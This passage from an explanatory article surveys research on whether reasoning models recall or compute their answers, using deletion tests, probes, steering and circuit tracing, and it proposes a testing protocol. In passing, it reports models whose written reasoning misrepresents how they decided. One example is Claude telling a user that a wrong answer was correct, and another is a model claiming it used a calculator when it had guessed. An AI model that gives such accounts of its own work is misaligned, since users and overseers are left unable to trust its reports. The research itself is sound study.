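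Later studies leave the same ambiguity. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already strongly favoured one option. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models depend more on their written reasoning in languages with less training text, though its estimates vary between tests. A model may strongly favour an option, or depend less on written reasoning in English, because it remembers the answer or because the question is easy for it.

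Some researchers call reasoning "unfaithful" whenever the model gives the same answer without it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the test that replaces all the reasoning with three dots and applies this rule. Under this rule, good working for 264 + 964 counts as unfaithful if the model can also do the sum without it.

### Scoring individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored each reasoning step separately in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, because deleting all the reasoning can't show which steps mattered. The researchers, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied open models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters.

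They stop the model after a step, make it answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. Then they slightly change the numbers in that step and measure the probability again. They make this comparison once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two differences:

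score = ½ (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. The model hardly needed the step in the original solution, but it could use the step when the earlier ones were unreliable.

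The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers changed numbers earlier in the solution but left a correct self-check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

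These percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. Early in a long solution, a model may be unable to give the right answer whatever the current step contains. Changing that step then makes little difference if the model has to answer immediately afterward, even if everything later builds on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that some of the written reasoning is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions, and the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened solutions. It still got 88% of its MATH problems right, while its average response shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. They report a 66% reduction,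 but that is the share of tokens that remained.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, also found a lot of surplus text in a collection of 277,534 reasoning steps, most of them labelled by an AI model. When models double-checked an answer, they seldom changed anything of substance. But prompting the model to reflect more fully fixed 43 of 62 cases where self-correction had failed.

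In unsuccessful solutions, the models tended to bring up similar known problems later and with weaker justification. Template recall might produce this pattern, but the labels describe only what the models wrote. Extra steps aren't evidence of recall in themselves, since a model can add them to an answer it worked out as easily as to one it remembered.

### Recovering from a planted mistake

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether memory explained their results. They placed an arithmetic mistake at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. The model's reasoning went on to reach ten eggs and $20, but its final answer was $18, which is correct.

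The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reasoning ended wrongly but the final answer was right. The problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. The three R1 models are smaller models trained on DeepSeek R1's output.

| Model | Original problems | Original problems, question hidden | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 12 | 49 |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 55 | 41 | 69 |
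| R1, 14 billion | 77 | 62 | 71 |
| R1, 32 billion | 74 | 67 | 72 |

GPT-5 created the rewritten problems by changing the names, numbers and setting. In one, Janet's eggs became 30 oranges, of which Carlos keeps six, juices eight and sells the rest for $1 each. The original answer of 18 would be wrong here, so the high recovery rates are good evidence that the models weren't simply remembering answers. They may still have used a familiar template, because each rewritten problem kept the original sequence of steps.

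Phan and colleagues conclude that the models silently detect the mistake, but a simpler explanation is possible. After finishing their reasoning, these models write a short solution for the user, and in the egg example that solution redoes the sum as 3 + 4 = 7. The answer may well have depended on these new written steps, even though it didn't depend on the corrupted reasoning.

The researchers hid the question to test whether the models were just solving the problem again. Recovery became less common but didn't disappear. But the corrupted reasoning about the eggs still contained every number needed to redo the calculation. A stricter test would let the model write only a number after its reasoning.

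The models seldom recovered from their own mistakes. When no errors were planted, they reached a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to notice, but a model may repeat its own mistake when it writes the final solution.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

Kambhampati's group also trained models on reasoning unrelated to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A standard search program called A* found a route through each maze, and its log of the squares it examined served as the written reasoning. One model trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct routes and logs. Another trained on the same mazes and routes, but with each log replaced by one from a different maze.

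On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct logs solved 79.9% and the model trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%. A model trained without any logs solved only 10.0%. In a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops and open areas, the one with swapped logs solved 89.1% of new mazes and the one with correct logs solved 56.2%. Reinforcement learning later raised the first swapped-log model to 99.5%, even though none of the logs it wrote was a valid search of the maze it was solving.

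The test mazes were new, so the model can't have memorized their routes. It must have worked them out with computation that its text didn't describe, much as small models can calculate while writing rows of dots. So nonsensical written reasoning is poor evidence that a model recalled its answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than what the text means. In a smaller version of the experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only some of the logs and recovered when they swapped all of them.

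The models had only about 380 million parameters, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B. The researchers also changed the training data, which matters because a model trained to work alongside irrelevant text may cope with it better than one that has learned to use its written reasoning. This may explain why ordinary open models did so much worse on competition problems when He and colleagues erased the models' reasoning.

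### Arguments that don't support the answer

Researchers can also detect a mismatch between reasoning and answer without editing the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed comparison questions, with each question asked ten times.

In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because the river is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, but this time its reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

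The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 13.5% of pairs and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on only two pairs with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. With 64,000 tokens it was inconsistent on slightly more pairs, partly because it invented reasons to answer questions that it had declined for lack of information at the smaller budget.

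Recall of facts, rather than of answers, may play a part in these contradictions. The wording of a question could affect which facts a model recalls, so that it gives a film different release dates in the two conversations. In a typical model, about half of the inconsistent pairs differed only in their facts. In 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

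Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for correct answers with obvious gaps in the reasoning, using problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but it did not prove that larger values of n have no solution.

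A stored answer would explain such a leap on an old problem. But the researchers also found 14 confirmed leaps on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training cutoffs. The models more likely guessed those answers, perhaps helped by training on similar problems in which only the smallest case works. Models with extended thinking took fewer of these shortcuts than their counterparts without it.

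### Whether longer thinking means more reasoning

If recalled answers came with short reasoning and worked-out answers with long reasoning, a tester could simply count tokens. The evidence doesn't support this.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, compared the length of a maze model's reasoning with the number of operations the A* search algorithm needed. The two were related on mazes like those in training, but not on very different ones. On grids with no walls, the easiest problems, the model found a valid route in only five of 100 cases and sometimes wrote until it hit its 32,000-token limit. The researchers conclude that length reflects "approximate recall" of the training data, not the difficulty of the problem.

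The model may have learned a search procedure that breaks down on unfamiliar layouts, which would explain Valmeekam and colleagues' results at least as well. On new mazes of the familiar type, they found a rank correlation of 0.98 between reasoning length and maze difficulty, where 1 would mean that both put the mazes in the same order. The model had never seen these mazes, so it must have been adjusting its reasoning to each one. On one unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02, but the model solved none of those mazes, so the lengths come entirely from failed attempts.

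Long reasoning can also accompany wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models could infer what other people believe and found that errors clustered among the longest responses, especially on the hardest set of questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several AIME problems, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning and then fell. In multiplication, reasoning length hardly affected accuracy. R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with numbers of more than twelve.

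Developers can train models to write more on harder questions. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and wrote least on easy questions and most on hard ones. But the paper counts a question as easy if both this model and a comparison model got it right, which may have happened because the question appeared in both models' training data. To separate familiarity from difficulty, researchers would need to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems that are equally hard.

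### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In the best-known study of thinking length, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

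As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more and made more mistakes. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models began to write less, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini.

A model that wrote less because it remembered the solution should have got the puzzle right, so this drop isn't a sign of recall. It looks more like the model stopped before working out a solution.

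A comparison between two puzzles bears more directly on recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost perfectly, and with ten disks it made about 100 correct moves before its first error. Yet it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger versions of this puzzle because they are rare on the web.

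*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple study written largely by Claude Opus, disputes both the study's results and their interpretation. Its strongest point is that the study counted models as failing the river puzzle with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which has no solution. This invalidates the results for those larger puzzles, but not the failure with three pairs, because that version can be solved.

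Lawsen also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search. This difference would explain Claude's results without reference to its training data.

Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution would exceed 64,000 tokens at around 13 disks, but he acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models stopped before they had to, and cites one output stating that the model was stopping to keep its answer short.

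When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the answers in a small number of trials were correct. Asking for a program avoids the long list of moves, but it is a poor test of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could easily have memorized. Shojaee and colleagues had also given models the algorithm, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same point, so the models had difficulty carrying out the method, not remembering it.

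In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more, and it wrote less per request once it could no longer solve the puzzle, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

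The replies' criticisms held up better on the river puzzle. When the researchers used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The puzzle's difficulty seems to depend on how many sequences work, which supports Lawsen's point about counting moves.

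All these results come from models available in 2025, so they don't test Bubeck's statement that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem.

### Models that think little in everyday use

A model with adaptive thinking can skip its written reasoning on its own. The clearest documented case is in the Claude Code transcripts that Boris Cherny of Anthropic examined.

Users' impressions that a model has started to think less are weaker evidence. Anthropic hides Claude's raw reasoning, so a missing summary doesn't prove that the model wrote no reasoning. A fast answer doesn't prove this either, because speed also depends on the company's servers.

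Even when a developer confirms that a model did no extended thinking, the model may have reasoned in the answer itself. For example, a legal memo that sets out the facts, applies a rule to them and then reaches a conclusion contains intermediate steps. If the memo instead opens with its conclusion, the model reached that conclusion before writing any of the analysis.

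## Measurements of the model's internal state

When a model's legal memo opens with its conclusion, a reader can't tell from the text how the model reached it. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can look at the numbers it computes while it reads the question and writes each token. They can often read an answer from these numbers long before it appears in the text, but finding out where that answer came from is harder.

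### Activations, probes and steering

Each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers called activations for every token. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training. A single activation rarely means anything, so researchers look for patterns across many.

A probe is a small classifier that does this automatically. Suppose a researcher records a model's activations just after it reads each of 500 yes-or-no questions, and trains a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from them. If the probe also works on 500 new questions, the activations contained information about the answer before the model wrote anything. Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

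A high probe score doesn't prove that the model had settled on an answer. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the answer, such as the topic of the question. Even if the internal state does encode the answer, the model may not use it later.

Steering tests whether the pattern has any effect. The researcher averages the activations for "yes" cases and for "no" cases, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model is writing:

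new activations = old activations + α × (average for yes − average for no)

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards "no". If adding the scaled pattern changes the model's answers more often than adding a random vector of the same size, the pattern can influence the answer. This test doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

### Reading the answer part way through

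*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The multiple-choice questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

The researchers tried to predict each model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning in three ways. First, they trained a probe that learns which of the tokens so far to weight most, because simpler probes that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance. Second, they got a forced answer by cutting the reasoning off and asking the model to choose. Third, they used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. It read the text so far and output the option the reasoning had settled on, or "N/A" if that couldn't be determined. The monitor had only the information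 that a human reader would have.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues divided each response into steps of 5% of its length and fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy. They then compared how steeply the curves rose:

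gap = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|, averaged over the response

If the probe's accuracy stays at 90% while the monitor's rises steadily from 40% to 90%, the slopes are 0 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is zero.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
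| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning on MMLU is "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided when its answer can already be read from its internal state. They consider the reasoning on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions more genuine. The DeepSeek-R1 results fit that conclusion well, but GPT-OSS's gap on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU.

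Another problem is that the measure compares slopes, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would produce a gap of zero. And because the monitor could answer "N/A", it will do badly at first whenever a model discusses all the options before naming one, as a careful person might even when already fairly sure.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's probability for one option rose to 90% while the model reasoned as if the code were in Python 2. At step 38 the model noticed the version, and both the text and the probe switched to another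 option.

Reversals like this one usually accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never dropped below that. These responses contained 2.0 reversals (backtracking, reconsidering or a sudden realisation) per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The paper's abstract overstates this difference with its claim that reversals occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts.

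The timing within a response is much less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change before the probe's reading did. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers defined a jump and how many steps they looked ahead.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine open models on seven question sets. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which token each layer would predict. They counted a step as aligned if the correct answer had passed 30% probability inside the model and appeared in the text, or had done neither. On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. Of the mismatches, 58.0%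 came at steps where the internal answer had stopped changing, and replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy.

Their results for individual models are erratic, however. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, about 90% of steps were aligned in the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but only 19% in the one with 14 billion. It's hard to see why the middle-sized model would reason so differently from the other two, so the measure may reflect something technical, such as how each model formats its answers.

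### Answers that are readable before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their five main models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and weren't reasoning models. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the five.

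| Task | Example | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social judgement | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | Is a sentence about a footballer plausible? | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.69–0.88 |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, which was also the task where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of these questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. One would expect both results if the models worked out these answers while writing.

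Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions. Sometimes the models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct and only the conclusion changed, as when a model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that statement implausible. But many steered responses were confused. In a sample of 200, a judging model found that 108 contained false statements and also reached a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

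Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards "yes" or "no" instead of changing an earlier decision. They acknowledge this and say that stopping the steering before the final answer would help distinguish between these two explanations.

They also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did considerably worse on it than on the other models for every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task, even anachronisms. So a probe can read an answer in advance even when what it reads doesn't control the model's final answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on their written steps because reinforcement learning rewards steps that lead to correct answers.

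Two other small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, were easier to steer in a study of decisions about tool use. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gave them two sets of requests along with descriptions of software tools, and the models had to decide whether to use one. Before the first token of reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of those four cases. The probe's accuracy fell early in the reasoning and then recovered. Its initial prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

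At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it couldn't play music. When the researchers steered it towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user must have wanted the volume control and set the volume to 100.

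These early decisions can't be stored answers in any simple sense, because they depend on comparing a particular request with a particular list of tools. They also may not be decisions, because some requests came with no tools, and a probe could predict "no tool" for those just by detecting the empty list.

### Recalled or quickly computed

Finding an answer early with a probe doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out in a single pass. Deleting the written reasoning has the same limitation.

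The results on model size are ambiguous in the same way. Boppana and colleagues found that answers to MMLU questions became readable earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, and suggest that this is because larger models store more knowledge. Because MMLU emphasises facts, stored knowledge is a more likely explanation than quicker computation. But a model can know a historical term without having memorised the test question about it.

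*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tries to separate the two explanations. It covers three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages. The researchers selected the problems that each model solved at least once in ten attempts with no written reasoning, since the model might have remembered those answers. They then tested the models on a version of each problem with one number changed and on a reworded version.

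The table gives the English results.

| Parameters | Number changed: old answer, no reasoning | Number changed: old answer, with reasoning | Reworded: correct, no reasoning | Reworded: correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

When the models couldn't write any reasoning, they gave the original answer to about 30% of the altered problems. This is an upper limit on recall, because a check found that about 10% of the altered problems had accidentally kept the original answer. The researchers conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly compute them.

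The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The comparison counts only how often the models gave the old answer, not how often they found the new one. A model that gave neither hadn't recalled the old answer, but it may not have computed anything useful either. The reworded problems help only partly, because they kept all the original numbers, which might be enough for a model to recall a stored answer. The most direct evidence of fast computation would be a high rate of correct new answers with no written reasoning.

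On AIME problems, the same models rarely had the answer early in any language. This makes widespread recall of AIME answers unlikely in these models, because a stored answer to a hard problem should be available as early as a stored answer to an easy one.

Boppana and colleagues didn't alter their questions, so their gap measure can't be used to distinguish recall from quick computation. Using a probe on altered questions would help. If the probe found the original question's answer early in the reasoning, and the text later switched to the altered question's answer, that would be good evidence that the model recalled an answer and then corrected it by reasoning.

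### Looking for memory and reasoning in different places

If models used different internal mechanisms for recall and reasoning, researchers could check which was active instead of altering questions. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference in four small models that aren't reasoning models. They averaged the models' activations separately for questions that need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and questions that need memory, such as the capital of the United States. The direction between the two averages clearly separated the two groups. In Llama 3 8B, activations along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each of a set of exam questions required.

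Steering Llama towards reasoning raised its score on the school maths problems in GSM8K from 49% to 53%. Steering it the other way raised its score on questions about little-known facts from 33% to 36%. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered their scores less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, which has the same problems with new numbers. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of GSM8K.

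This last result is the most relevant to recall because it compares problems that need the same method. The separation itself is less impressive, since arithmetic problems and trivia questions differ in many ways. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), a single direction in a model with 0.6 billion parameters separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length with an AUC of 1.00, but a program that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99. The direction may therefore represent the kind of question rather than how the model answers it, so a recalled answer to an arithmetic problem could still register as "reasoning".

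Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. The two groups of questions were just as easy to separate in that version, but the direction had changed considerably. Its similarity to the original direction was 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Researchers would therefore need to find the direction again after each round of training.

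Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, examined a model's parameters instead of its activations. Changing the parameters slightly can make the model worse at predicting text, by an amount that depends on the direction of the change. Some directions affect predictions for many texts because they carry out commonly used operations. Others matter a lot for one memorised passage but hardly at all for anything else, so their average effect is small. The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens, then removed the directions with small average effects from three layers of OLMo 2 7B.

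The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

This is stronger evidence of a physical difference between verbatim recall and reasoning, because the researchers removed part of the model and observed the effect. It also shows that this difference is not the same as the one between facts and mathematics. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, including 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

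Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its arithmetic, or that exact calculation may depend on narrow, specialised parts of the network that the edit also removed. On factual questions, the model lost most of its accuracy on who runs which company, but almost none on which city is a country's largest. A worked solution may therefore combine a general method with small pieces of stored or specialised knowledge, which would make it hard to classify the whole solution as recall or reasoning.

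### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's circuit tracing examines how a model produces a single response. It breaks the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a concept or a number ending in 6. It then produces a diagram of which features activated which others. According to ht0324's review of the work, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers test the diagram by switching features on or off or swapping them, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

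*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no extended thinking, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which isn't the calculation the tracing found. The last-digit path resembles a small memorised table, but the model used it as part of a procedure that works for many sums.

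Anthropic also asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423, multiply it by five and round down, which it couldn't easily do. In one version, the user said they had got 4 and asked the model to check. The model divided 4 by five and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which made the user's answer seem correct. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, when the model got the same problem without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace showed that it had guessed.

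A reader commenting on Anthropic's post compares the backward reasoning to how Claude writes rhymes, choosing the last word of a line first and then writing towards it. In the cosine problem, the target came from the user, not from training. A probe might have found the 4 before the model wrote any steps, and a researcher with only that result could have mistaken it for a memorised answer.

Tracing can distinguish these cases, but it's slow and incomplete. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand its output for a prompt of a few dozen words. A current model's written reasoning can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

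## How to test a model on a complex analytical task

Tracing how a model produced even a short answer takes hours and requires access to the model's parameters. Most people who want to know whether a model analyses legal disputes or recites famous judgments lack the time and access to do this. But they can control the question, how much the model thinks and which sources it can consult. Varying all three together avoids some of the ambiguities of varying only one.

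The closest existing test is in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, which gave models altered and reworded arithmetic problems, with and without written reasoning. The protocol below is for tasks that need judgement, and it adds new cases, a condition with limited thinking, a measure of memory and a human control group.

### Four versions and three levels of thinking

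The tester collects cases with a published analysis, such as court judgments, business case studies or economics problems, and prepares four versions of each.

| Version | What differs from the original | What a lower score than on the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | – |
| Paraphrase | The wording and setting, but no fact that matters | The model depends on familiar wording |
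| Altered | One fact, which reverses the conclusion | The model depends on the familiar conclusion or method |
| Fresh | Everything: a specialist writes a new case of equal difficulty | Familiarity helps the model |

The model answers all four versions of each case with thinking off, limited and full, which makes 12 combinations, or cells. With 200 cases, a complete run produces 2,400 answers. Each answer needs its own conversation so that the model can't compare versions. Web search stays off because a model that can look up a judgment doesn't need to remember it or work it out.

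To keep the model from reasoning in its answer when thinking is off, the tester should ask for the conclusion in the first line, followed by the fact that decided it. The tester should use the same format in every combination of test conditions.

To test a model with limited thinking, Nwadike and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several thinking budgets and averaging the results. A model that passes 45% of altered cases with no thinking, 65% with a little and 80% with a lot would average 63%. The average favors models that need fewer steps, but the separate figures are more useful here because they show how much thinking the model needs before it accounts for the changed fact.

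With an open model, a tester can also cut the reasoning off partway and force an answer. If the remaining text already contains the answer, the model can simply copy it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Nemotron-32B often wrote the right answer within the first 20% of its steps and then went on reasoning.

A model's answers vary between attempts, so the tester should run each cell several times and report the average, not the best or worst attempt. The arithmetic check pooled ten attempts at each altered problem and counted a match if any of them gave the old answer, which makes recall look more common than it would be in a single attempt.

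Finally, the tester measures how well the model remembers each original, using separate conversations after the main test. One way is to show the model the beginning of the text and ask for the rest. Fascendini and colleagues tried showing 20%, 40%, 50% and 60% of their riddles before settling on 40%. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and after 60% little remained except a stock question such as "How is that possible?" Long cases will need their own pilot to choose how much to show. GPT-5.4 at first refused to continue four of the 30 riddles but continued them when the researchers asked again, so a refusal isn't evidence that the model doesn't remember the text.

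For court cases, the tester should also give the model only the names of the parties and ask for the ruling. A model may be able to reproduce the outcome of a judgment from its training data even if it can't quote the text.

### Donoghue v Stevenson as a test case

In August 1928, a friend bought Mrs Donoghue a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. It came in an opaque bottle with a metal cap. She alleged that she drank some before a decomposed snail floated out of the bottle, and that she became ill. She had no contract with the manufacturer, David Stevenson, but in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords held, by three to two, that he owed her a duty of care if her allegations were true.

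The bottle mattered to all three judges in the majority because it prevented anyone from checking the drink before it reached the consumer. Lord Atkin's rule covers goods that reach the consumer with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Lord Thankerton reasoned that Stevenson had brought himself into a direct relationship with the drinker by preventing such checks. Lord Macmillan suggested that a manufacturer's responsibility might end where someone in between has the means and opportunity to examine the product.

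Making the bottle clear and having the café owner inspect it is an obvious alteration that isn't enough to settle the new answer.

Lord Atkin's rule sets out when a manufacturer owes a duty, but it doesn't rule out a duty in other cases. The Canadian lawyers David, Borlack and Bawolska (2023), in *Products Liability*, describe the limit on the duty as a remark unnecessary to the decision, although later courts have treated it as law. Within several years, courts had also replaced the "possibility" of an examination with its "probability". This matters if the bottle is clear but nobody was likely to check it, since an examination would then be possible but not probable.

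Lawyers also disagree about whether an expected inspection cancels the manufacturer's duty or breaks the causal link between its carelessness and the injury. David and colleagues argue that it should do neither, because a 70% chance of inspection still leaves three in ten products to reach consumers unchecked. They are arguing for a change in the law rather than neutrally describing it, but a model's answer could reasonably differ from the tester's if it reflected this debate.

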